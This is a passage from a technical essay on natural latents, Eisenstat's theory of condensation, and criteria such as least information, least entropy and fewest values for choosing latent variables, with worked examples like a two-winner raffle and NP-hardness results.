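How serious this is depends on whether 50 bits counts as a small difference. It is tiny compared with a million bits, but moving either agent to the other's view takes odds of a quadrillion to one, and a single observation would almost always show which of them was right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is close to its maximum. Readers of the original post raised the related objection that a short, decisive message, such as the result of a good experiment, should be able to change which concepts an agent uses. On that view, the example shows that divergence is a poor measure of agreement, and the latents should differ.

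That reply doesn't restore the guarantee, because it doesn't specify which measure of agreement would. A partial remedy is for the agents to build their latents by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. In the counterexample, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits in the information they contain, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each latent value implies about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves a general bound of this kind, though the bound worsens as the number of observables grows.

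Another remedy is to require the latent to be robust from the start. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers a weighted mixture of several models and shows that if a latent stays approximately natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model. In the counterexample, neither a copy of X1 nor the constant latent passes this test. If the weights shift from Alice's view to Bob's, the copy can no longer be recovered from X2, and if they shift the other way, the constant latent leaves a million bits of dependence. Wentworth and Lorell concede that their theorems do not always hold when agents only roughly agree about the observables.

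## Using a separate latent for each group of observables

The constraints so far all apply to a single latent, which has to account for all the dependence among the observables. In the example of the three pairwise bits, the latent must therefore copy all the data, although each bit concerns only two of the observables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) assigns a latent to every group of observables and scores the whole collection by how little information from it is needed to answer questions about any group.

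Abram Demski explains the idea in *Condensation* (2025) with an information desk, where clerks keep notebooks tagged with the questions each one helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to keep the total length of the fetched notebooks small. With one huge notebook, the clerk fetches far more than a small question needs, while a separate notebook for each question repeats shared material whenever a visitor asks several. A notebook on differential equations, tagged with both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, avoids both problems.

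### The score

With n observables there are 2^n − 1 groups, counting single observables and the full set. Each group S has a latent Λ_S that contributes to the observables in S and may be constant. The only firm requirement is that the latents contributing to an observable together determine it.

A query asks for the values of some group A. Its conditioned score is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | Λ_T for every larger group T that contains S),

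where the sum covers every group S that has an observable in common with A. Any query that needs Λ_S also needs the latents of the larger groups containing S, so the score counts only what Λ_S adds to them. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which adds up the plain entropies H(Λ_S) and is never lower.

The latents that a query uses determine its answer, so score(A) is at least H(X_A), the joint entropy of the observables in A. The difference is called the excess, and in a perfect condensation it is zero for every group.

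The table shows four models of the shared bit example, where X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C).

| Latent of the pair | Latent of X1 alone | Latent of X2 alone | Score for X1 | Score for X2 | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Constant | Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | Constant | C | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Constant | A and B | A and C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A | B | C | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The lowest possible scores are 2, 2 and 3 bits, and only the last model reaches all three. A full copy in the latent of the pair reaches the lowest score for a query about both observables, but answering a query about X1 alone also requires reading C. In general, a full copy in the latent of the whole set scores H(X) on every query, so its excess is H(X) − H(X_A). Storing each observable separately gives no excess for single observables, but the excess for a larger group is the group's total correlation. Counting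 queries of all sizes therefore rules out both trivial models. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski uses the term "local relevance" for the resulting property that a typical question needs only a small part of the stored information.

The score also depends on which group a latent belongs to. In an example from Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026), a fair coin flip determines the topic of a three-word text, animals or tools, and each word is one of two words on that topic. The best model puts the topic in the latent for all three words and one more bit in the latent for each word. If the topic is in the latent for words 2 and 3 instead, the latent for word 1 must also include it. The topic is then read twice for a query about words 1 and 2, so answering it takes 4 bits instead of 3.

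### Pairwise bits and parity

For the three pairwise bits, we can put V in the latent of X1 and X2, T in the latent of X2 and X3, and U in the latent of X3 and X1, and leave the other four latents constant. A query about one observable reads 2 bits, and a query about two or three reads all 3. In each case this equals the entropy of the observables queried, so the condensation is perfect. The latents hold the same 3 bits as a full copy, but each bit is now labeled with the observables it connects.

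The parity triple has no perfect condensation. For three observables, zero excess gives seven equations, one per query, for the seven amounts that the latents add to the scores. The equations have only one solution, in which the latent of all three observables adds

I(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2 | X3).

This quantity is the interaction information. For the parity triple it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, and no latent can have negative entropy. Demski explains that even an approximately perfect condensation can be impossible because interaction information can be negative. By the same equations, the parity triple's excesses for the three single observables and for the full set must total at least 1 bit, so at least one of the four is 0.25 bits or more.

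Two different models reach that total of 1 bit. One stores the three bits separately and has 1 bit of excess for the full set. The other is the natural description of the hallway lamp. It puts each switch's position in the latent for that switch and the lamp, and its only excess is for a query about the lamp alone, which requires reading two switch positions to get one bit. Which model is better depends on how often each query comes up. A perfect condensation is best under any weighting of the queries, but when none exists, the analyst has to choose the weights.

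With more bits, separate storage gets the better score. If 20 bits are uniform over the combinations with an even number of ones, any 19 of them are independent. Storing all 20 separately is perfect for every query except the one about the full set, which has an excess of 1 bit. An exact mediator would need 19 bits.

A perfect condensation may not exist even when the solution has no negative amounts. James and Crutchfield's distribution has the same entropies as the three pairwise bits, so solving the equations again gives 1 bit for the latent of each pair. But any two of its observables share only the bit common to all three, so there is nothing to put in those latents.

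### Existence and agreement

A model that satisfies the basic requirement is a perfect condensation exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every observable in S determines Λ_S by itself.
- Given the latents of the larger groups containing S, Λ_S is independent of all other latents except those of smaller groups inside S.

The first condition follows from the queries about single observables. If the latents contributing to X1 determine it and have no more entropy than it does, then X1 must determine them too. The second condition follows from the query about the full set, because the terms of the score add up to the latents' joint entropy only if they don't overlap.

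Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same observables, say Alice's and Bob's. For any group S of observables, Alice's latents for S and all larger groups containing S together determine Bob's latents for the same groups, and vice versa.

The proof extends the argument that every mediator determines every redundant latent. Each observable in S determines W, so Bob's latents that contribute to that observable also determine W. For any two observables in S, Bob's latents that contribute to the first but not the second are independent of those that contribute to the second but not the first, given the latents that contribute to both. The shared latents therefore act as a mediator and determine W. Repeating this step for each remaining observable in S shows that Bob's latents that contribute to all of S determine W.

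The same proof applies to W and to any other variable that each observable in S determines. The latents of S and of the groups above it therefore together carry the same information as the common part of S. We can test whether a perfect condensation exists by setting every Λ_S to the common part of its group and checking whether the score for the full set equals H(X). In the noisy copy, the common part of the pair is constant, so the score is 2 bits. The joint entropy is only 1.469 bits, so no perfect condensation exists.

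Agreement applies to these bundles of latents, not to each latent separately. In the three-word example, Alice might store a word's second bit unchanged, while Bob stores its exclusive-or with the topic. The two stored bits are independent, but once the topic is known, each determines the other.

### From condensations to natural latents and back

Results from March 2026 connect condensations with natural latents in both directions. If every excess in a model is at most ε, then for any group A, combining all the latents that contribute to at least two of its observables gives an approximate weak natural latent of A. Given this combined latent, at most ε bits of dependence remain within A, and given all but one of A's observables, at most ε bits of uncertainty remain about the latent. For the three pairwise bits, this latent is the full copy that weak redundancy allows, and the condensation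 divides it into its three parts.

To get a strong natural latent, the latents that contribute to all of A must also contain nearly everything shared within A. Suppose those latents leave at most δ bits of uncertainty about the combined latent. Then each observable in A still determines them to within ε bits, and the dependence they leave within A is at most ε + |A|δ bits, where |A| is the number of observables in A. When A is a pair, the combined latent consists of exactly those latents, so δ is zero. The three pairwise bits fail the condition because no latent contributes to all three observables, so δ is 3 bits.

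In the other direction, put a natural latent Λ in the latent of the full set and each observable in a latent of its own. The excess for a group A is then

H(Λ | X_A) + TC(X_A | Λ),

the uncertainty that the group leaves about Λ plus the dependence that Λ leaves within the group. If the redundancy and mediation errors are each at most ε, no excess is larger than 2ε. An exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation, and because no group is larger than the full set, the agreement theorem then reduces to the uniqueness of natural latents.

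For two observables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent does. With more observables, a perfect condensation requires every pair to have an exact natural latent. A little noise in the measurements is therefore enough to rule out a perfect condensation, just as it is enough to rule out an exact natural latent.

When Λ is a function of two observables, the three excesses are its two redundancy errors and its leftover dependence. Minimising the sum of the excesses, instead of requiring each to be zero, can therefore give a trivial latent again, as minimising the total error did for the noisy copy.

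### Agreement between imperfect models

If all excesses in both models are at most ε, the agreement proof still works, but each step adds an error. For a group of m observables, Bob's latents for that group and those above it leave at most (2m − 1)ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's, which is 3ε for a pair and 19ε for ten observables. Eisenstat's general theorem is more flexible because it allows a larger set of Bob's latents to be used to recover information that has leaked into neighbouring ones.

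Small groups often have large excesses even in a sensible model. Consider a coin that lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, with equal probability. The bias belongs in the latent of all the flips, and the excess for a group is the uncertainty about the bias that remains after seeing that group, which is 0.469 bits for one flip, 0.138 for three and 0.003 for ten. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives a similar example in which strings of program code replace the latents and their lengths replace entropy. For an image of two red squares, a query about one red pixel needs a main program, the concept of a red square and the details of that particular square, which is a lot of code for one pixel. A query about the whole square needs the same three strings, but its score is close to the minimum.

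In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat responds with almost perfect condensation, in which any sufficiently large part of a latent's group must reveal the latent, but single observables no longer have to. In his example, many dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls of, say, two different dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but a die's bias can be an acceptable latent for the observations that involve it if there are enough of them.

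How closely two such models agree depends on whether different latents have groups that differ by enough observables, which Eisenstat calls being well separated. If both models are well separated, he expects their latents to match one to one. If only one is, its latents match sets of the other's. If neither is, a small set of latents in each model still determines each latent in the other. He describes these results informally and wants more natural examples of where they apply. The condition can be hard to meet. In a visual scene, for example, a tree and one of its branches might each have a latent, but if the branch makes up much of the visible tree, their groups of observables are too similar.

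A random walk shows the weakest kind of agreement, with latents that are copies of observables. We can divide the time interval at some point near the middle, let the latent of the whole interval be the walk's position at that point, then do the same for each half, and so on. Given the position at a cut, the walk before it is independent of the walk after it, so these copies satisfy the independence condition exactly. Two models with different cut points have different latents, but a few latents from one model give a good estimate of any latent in the other. Here a copied observable is a useful summary of its surroundings, and the choice of which observable to copy is partly arbitrary.

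### Computing the scores

The number of groups doubles with each added observable. Eight observables have 255 groups, and fifty have more than a quadrillion. The theory also defines what a good model is but gives no method for finding one.

Kirchner made a first attempt at computing the scores, using features from small language models. The observables were the words or tokens at each position in a short text. The candidate latents came from sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity using many features, only a few of them active at once. On artificial data with seven known yes-or-no latents, these features achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing each token separately. On the openings of children's stories, they also did better than principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation. But principal component analysis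 did better when the shared information was which of 50 words had appeared, because each autoencoder feature represented only a single word.

Kirchner assigned each feature to a group using its mutual information with each token. That worked for the three-word example but would fail for the hallway lamp, where a switch's position has no mutual information with the state of the lamp. The experiments also did not test agreement, for instance by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they place the same information in the same groups.

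## Which latent each constraint selects

Most searches for hidden structure look for a single latent rather than one for each group of observables. The latent they find depends on the constraint, even when the joint distribution is known exactly and the search is perfect.

### Five latents for the noisy copy

The table shows the scores of five latents for the noisy copy with a flip probability of 0.1. The symmetric latent carries the least information of any mediator, and the lopsided one has the least entropy.

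| Latent | Values | Information | Entropy | Leftover dependence | Deterministic redundancy error | Stochastic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of X1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Copy of both | 4 | 1.469 | 1.469 | 0 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Symmetric | 2 | 0.873 | 1 | 0 | 0.596 | 0.342 |
| Lopsided | 2 | 0.948 | 0.991 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.417 |

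Everything except the number of values is in bits, and each redundancy error is the sum for the two observables.

Limiting the latent to two values excludes only one of the four exact mediators, the copy of both bits. Requiring both exact mediation and exact redundancy excludes all five latents.

Adding the leftover dependence to the redundancy error changes only the constant latent's total, which rises from 0 to 0.531. The copy of X1 has the lowest deterministic total, 0.469, and the symmetric latent has a higher one than the constant latent. The symmetric latent has the lowest stochastic total of the five, and the copy of X1 is third. The order changes because only the deterministic errors include the symmetric latent's own randomness.

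A noisy summary of both bits beats all five on the stochastic total, at about 0.27 bits. This summary usually equals the shared value when the bits agree and is a fair coin toss when they differ. *A visual guide to natural latents* uses coloured grids to illustrate a similar trade-off, in which tossing a coin to label the ambiguous combinations removes a redundancy error but introduces some leftover dependence.

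The choice of constraint can also change a factual conclusion. In the example of the two actors, the food is actually tainted on 10% of nights. The estimate is 7.8% with the least-information latent, 6% with the least-entropy latent, and 17% with a copy of the leading lady's illness, which a cap of two values permits. All of these latents fit the record of illnesses equally well.

### A raffle with two winners

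The disagreement can be much larger than a fraction of a bit. Suppose a raffle sells 1,024 tickets and draws two different winning tickets, numbered X1 and X2, in that order. The numbers depend on each other only because the same ticket can't win twice, so their mutual information is just 0.0014 bits.

The joint distribution is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and equal entries everywhere else. It has full rank. If a weighted sum of its rows were zero, then in each column the weights of all rows but one would sum to zero, so each weight would equal the total of all the weights. The weights would then all be equal, and their total would be 1,024 times each one, so they must all be zero. If a mediator has k values, the matrix is a weighted sum of k product distributions, each of rank one, so its rank is at most k. Every mediator therefore needs at least 1,024 values, which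 is the number that a copy of X1 or a copy of X2 has.

One mediator carries much less information than either copy. The organiser could divide the tickets at random between two drums, 512 in each, and draw the first winner from one drum and the second from the other. All pairs of different tickets would still be equally likely, and the two draws would be independent given the contents of the drums. The contents of the first drum are therefore a mediator. Knowing them reduces the number of equally likely results from 1,024 × 1,023 (19.9986 bits of uncertainty) to 512 × 512 (18 bits), so the mediator carries 1.9986 bits, compared with 10 bits for a copy of X1.

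No mediator carries less information. Given any value of a mediator, some set of tickets could win first and some set could win second. By conditional independence, any ticket in the first set can occur with any ticket in the second. Because no ticket can win twice, the sets don't overlap. They therefore allow at most 512 × 512 combinations, which leaves at most 18 bits of uncertainty about the winners.

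Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, derive a general bound of this kind from the largest block of possible combinations, where a block pairs every value in some set of rows with every value in some set of columns. When all possible combinations are equally likely, the least information is at least

log2(number of possible combinations / size of the largest block).

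The shared bit has eight combinations in two blocks of four, which gives 1 bit. With three observables, boxes replace blocks. The parity triple has four combinations, and no box can hold more than one of them, so it needs four boxes, which gives 2 bits.

The random drums can be filled in more than 10^306 ways, so the latent has about 1,019 bits of entropy. The organiser can use far fewer fillings by writing each ticket number as ten binary digits and choosing at random one of the 1,023 nonempty sets of digit positions. Tickets with an even number of ones in those positions go in one drum, and the rest go in the other. Any two different tickets are in different drums for exactly 512 of the 1,023 choices, so every pair remains equally likely. Including which drum comes first, this latent has 2,046 values and carries the same 1.9986 bits, but its entropy is 11 bits, still more than a copy's.

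A latent with lower entropy records the leading digits that the two winning numbers share, and which number has a 1 in the next position. Given this record, each number's remaining digits are uniformly random and independent of the other's, so the record is a mediator. It is also a function of the data. The numbers differ in their first digit about half the time, in which case the record has only two possible values. The record's entropy is 3.98 bits.

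| Latent for the raffle | Values | Information | Entropy | Leftover dependence | Deterministic redundancy error | Stochastic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of X1 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.999 | 9.999 |
| Drums filled by digit sets | 2,046 | 1.999 | 10.999 | 0 | 19.997 | 1.997 |
| Shared leading digits | 2,046 | 3.979 | 3.979 | 0 | 3.978 | 3.978 |

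The lowest entropy a mediator can have is between 1.9986 and 3.98 bits, since entropy is never less than information. If the number of tickets rises to any larger power of two, the drums still carry less than 2 bits of information and the record of leading digits still has less than 4 bits of entropy, but the minimum number of values a mediator can have grows in step with the number of tickets.

Counting values differs so much from measuring entropy here because counting treats rare values the same as common ones. More than half of the values of the leading-digits record account for only 0.1% of draws. *On Exact and ∞-Rényi Common Informations* (2018) places the two criteria in one family of entropies with an adjustable order. Order 0 depends only on the number of values, while order 1 is ordinary entropy, in which each value counts in proportion to its probability.

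The number of values a mediator needs also depends on whether the fit must be exact. A single exact mediator for m independent raffles needs at least 1,024^m values, because the ranks of the matrices multiply. Bruno and Vaccaro cite a result of Braun, Jain, Lee and Pokutta that connects the least information to the number of values needed for many copies of a distribution when a small error is allowed. In the raffle, allowing this error reduces the growth from a factor of 1,024 per draw to about 4.

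Any practical tolerance selects the constant latent instead, because the constant latent leaves only 0.0014 bits of dependence. This choice is reasonable for predicting the winners, but it discards a rule that has no exceptions.

Kocaoglu and colleagues' two tests for hidden causes, which use the size of a mediator, also conflict in the raffle. In an ordinary draw, the first winner directly affects the second by removing a ticket. The test by number of values correctly indicates no hidden cause, because no mediator has fewer values than the observables. The test by entropy would probably indicate one incorrectly, because a mediator with 3.98 bits is much simpler than observables with 10 bits each. If the organiser had used the drums, the joint distribution would be identical and so would the test results, but a hidden common cause would explain all the dependence, so the test by number of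 values would be wrong and the test by entropy would probably be right.

### Where the constraints agree

In the shared bit example, every constraint selects the bit A, because A is a natural latent and therefore the smallest mediator by every measure. The least information constraint is the only one that also allows the latent to include extra randomness alongside A.

For any two observables with finitely many values, the measures have a fixed order, which combines results from Karakasis and Saad and from Bruno and Vaccaro:

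entropy of the common part ≤ mutual information ≤ least information ≤ least entropy ≤ log2(fewest values).

For the shared bit, all five quantities are 1. For the noisy copy, they are 0, 0.531, 0.873, 0.991 and 1. For the raffle, they range from 0 to 10. When a natural latent exists, the first four are equal. The last can be larger if the latent's values are not equally likely, but the natural latent still has the fewest values of any mediator.

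The capacity constraints can also all select the same trivial latent. Suppose again that X1 is a fair bit and that X2 equals X1 but is missing 30% of the time. A copy of X1 has the fewest values, the least information and the least entropy of any mediator. Its total error is 0.3 bits by either measure, compared with 0.7 for the constant latent. It is not natural, because it can't be recovered from X2 when X2 is missing. So even when all three constraints select the same latent, another agent's latent may not contain it.

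This is because the criteria serve different purposes. Minimizing the number of values gives the shortest list of classes within which the observables are independent. That is useful for sorting survey respondents into types, but a list of 1,024 classes would be a poor summary of a raffle. Minimizing information gives the explanation of the dependence that reveals the least about the data. Minimizing entropy counts everything in the latent, including randomness that reveals nothing about the data, which is appropriate when someone has to store or send the latent. Exact redundancy identifies what anyone else who explains the dependence must also know. Wentworth and Lorell need such shared information to guarantee translation, but the noisy copy and the raffle have none.

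Two of these questions can be posed in the Gray–Wyner network, which has a common link to both receivers and a private link to each. Least information is the lowest common rate when the total rate is as low as possible. Yu and Tan's monograph *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) describes the entropy of the common part as the highest common rate when neither receiver gets more bits, common and private together, than its own observable requires. For the noisy copy, these rates are 0.873 and 0 bits, respectively. The first receiver doesn't need bits that describe only X2, so a scheme that sends neither receiver unneeded bits can't use the common link, although a scheme with the lowest total rate must use it.

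### Deciding whether anything beats a copy

Whether a copy carries the least information can depend on the size of the largest block in the table of joint probabilities. Bruno and Vaccaro consider tables with n rows in which each row has d positive entries and all positive entries are equal. A copy of X1 carries log2 n bits, and they prove that this is the least possible exactly when no block has more than d entries.

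One direction follows from the bound above. There are nd combinations, so if no block is larger than d, a mediator must carry at least log2(nd/d) = log2 n bits. For the other direction, suppose a larger block exists. A latent can then use the block a small fraction of the time and copy X1 otherwise. The data are more uncertain within the block than within a row. The remaining rows become slightly uneven, but if the fraction is small enough, this lowers the uncertainty by less than the block raises it.

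The rule explains why a copy is the best latent for the missing reports at 30% but not at 90%. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that least information and the entropy of the common part depend only on the features of each observable that help predict the other, so we can replace each report with one of several equivalent codes without changing either quantity. In this example, each value of X1 has ten equally likely codes for X2. With 30% missing, three of the ten mean "missing" and are the same for both values of X1, while the other seven reveal it. The largest block that spans both rows has 2 × 3 = 6 entries, fewer than the ten in a single row, so the copy is best. With 90% missing, the block has 18 entries, so the copy is no longer best. The best latent changes at 50%, which agrees with the formula Kumar and colleagues quote for this pair.

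In the raffle, each row has 1,023 positive entries and the largest block has 262,144, so the copy loses by a wide margin.

Finding the largest block is hard in general because it is equivalent to the maximum edge biclique problem. Given a list of which people belong to which clubs, that problem is to find a group of people and a group of clubs such that every person in the first belongs to every club in the second, with as many memberships as possible. Its yes-or-no version is NP-complete. Bruno and Vaccaro convert any instance of that version into a table of probabilities where a copy of X1 carries the least information exactly when the answer is no. Deciding whether any latent carries less information than the copy is therefore NP-hard.

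The proof for entropy requires a different table, because adding a rarely used latent value can raise entropy even when it lowers information. The argument works if a large block holds more than e (about 2.7) times the probability of a row, so rows are duplicated until the block reaches that threshold. Each row also gets one private column, so that every mediator needs at least one value for that row alone. With these changes, deciding whether any mediator has less entropy than the copy is NP-hard too.

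Very precise approximation is also hard. If N combinations have positive probability, then unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the least information to within 1/(8N²) bits or the least entropy to within 1/(2N) bits. For a table with 1,000 such combinations, these tolerances are about 0.0000001 and 0.0005 bits. The theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm accurate to a hundredth of a bit, which would be enough for most data analysis. Bruno and Vaccaro prove similar results for tables where every combination is possible, so removing the zeros from the table doesn't make the problem easy.

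The common part is much easier to find. A program can label the table's connected blocks and check whether the observables are independent within each block, all in time roughly proportional to the table's size. This check shows whether an exact natural latent exists.

### Noise and additional observables

Ease of computation is of limited use if a slight change in the measurements makes the result disappear. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) contrasts the two classical quantities. The least information changes continuously with the joint distribution, but the entropy of the common part does not. If each observable in the shared bit example misreports A one time in a thousand, the common part becomes constant, while the least information falls only from 1 bit to 0.998. A is the latent that attains this minimum, because it lies midway between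 the two reports, as the symmetric latent does between the bits of the noisy copy.

Private details of one observable, which do not help predict the other, affect neither quantity. Adding a hundred private coin tosses to X1 leaves the least information and the common part unchanged but makes a copy of X1 100 bits larger. This makes copies easier to exclude. Errors in the shared part, however, make exact redundancy harder to satisfy.

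Redundancy works better when continuous observables share something exactly. Suppose two instruments record the same real number T without error, along with private noise. T is a natural latent. But every mediator determines T and therefore carries infinitely many bits, so minimising information can't distinguish T from a copy of both recordings. *Common Information Dimension* (2023) describes the same problem for normally distributed vectors, whose Wyner common information is infinite if some combination of the first vector's components exactly equals a combination of the second's.

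When an observable is added, the least information, the least entropy and the smallest number of values never fall, whereas the common part never grows. Liu and colleagues point out this contrast between the least information, which is Wyner's quantity, and the common part.

Like the mediators, the largest weakly redundant latent never shrinks as observables are added, because a latent that can be computed with any one of n observables missing can still be computed with any one of n + 1 missing. In the example of the three pairwise bits, it is V for the first two observables and grows to include U, V and T when the third is added. The two kinds of redundancy are equivalent for two observables, but adding more has opposite effects on their largest latents.

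Adding observables can also make the constraints select more similar latents. With a third noisy copy of the same hidden coin, the coin becomes the only mediator with two values, and it is also a mediator with the least information. In the theatre troupe example, a third diner likewise fixes the estimate of how often the food is bad at 10%, if the latent may have only two values. This works because the new observable depends on the same cause as the others. If the new observable instead shares a separate bit with each of the others, as in the example of the three pairwise bits, the mediator must hold more information.

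The table compares the criteria for observables with finitely many values.

| Criterion | Does a latent always exist? | Is it unique? | Effect of a little noise | Effect of adding an observable | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest values | Yes | Often not for two observables | The number can jump | The number never falls | NP-hard |
| Least information | Yes | Not always | Small change | The minimum never falls | NP-hard |
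| Least entropy | Yes | Not always | Small change | The minimum never falls | NP-hard |
| Exact mediation and strong redundancy | Rarely | Yes | Usually no latent remains | The common part never grows | Fast |

Latents count as the same here if they differ only by relabelling or, for least information, by extra randomness. In the raffle, the latent of least information is not unique. Drums filled completely at random and drums filled by digit sets carry the same 1.9986 bits, but they are different latents. Every minimiser divides the tickets into two equal halves, since nothing else leaves 18 bits of uncertainty, but the distribution does not determine which halves. Karakasis and Saad warn that even when a factorization is unique among those with a given number of terms, the latent of least information may not be unique, because Wyner's criterion also compares factorizations with different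 numbers of terms.

### Comparisons on simulated data

Few experiments have applied several constraints to the same data. Gillen and Harwood's searches over pairs of bits come close, since they compared the best function of the data with the best latent of any kind. For the noisy copy with a flip probability of 0.11, the best function is a trivial latent, while the best latent of any kind is a noisy summary of both bits.

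*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) compares three ways of modelling one simulated dataset. Each sample contains 36 points in a plane, drawn from four clusters that form two groups. Clusters in the same group have nearby centres, and all four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

The first model generates the points one at a time, with each point depending on all the earlier ones. The second generates them all from one long random vector, as many neural networks do. The third has separate latents for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the common shape, and adds private noise to each point. All three can represent the same joint distribution, so we can't choose between them by how well they fit the points.

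Penalizing the latents needed for all 36 points together gives the third model no advantage, because the sequential model already reaches the minimum for that query and the second model's single vector also scores well. Penalizing the latents needed for every subset of points changes the ranking. A query about one point requires the entire vector in the second model, and a query about the last point requires everything before it in the sequential model. In the third model, a query about one point requires only the latents for the shape and for that point's cluster, group and noise.

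The third model scores best on most groups, but not perfectly, because a few points don't reveal the exact centre of their cluster. The example shows that the penalty can distinguish between models that fit equally well, including one that stores everything in a single latent. But the data was designed to have a hierarchy of clusters, so the example doesn't show how often the same penalty would recover the right structure in real data.
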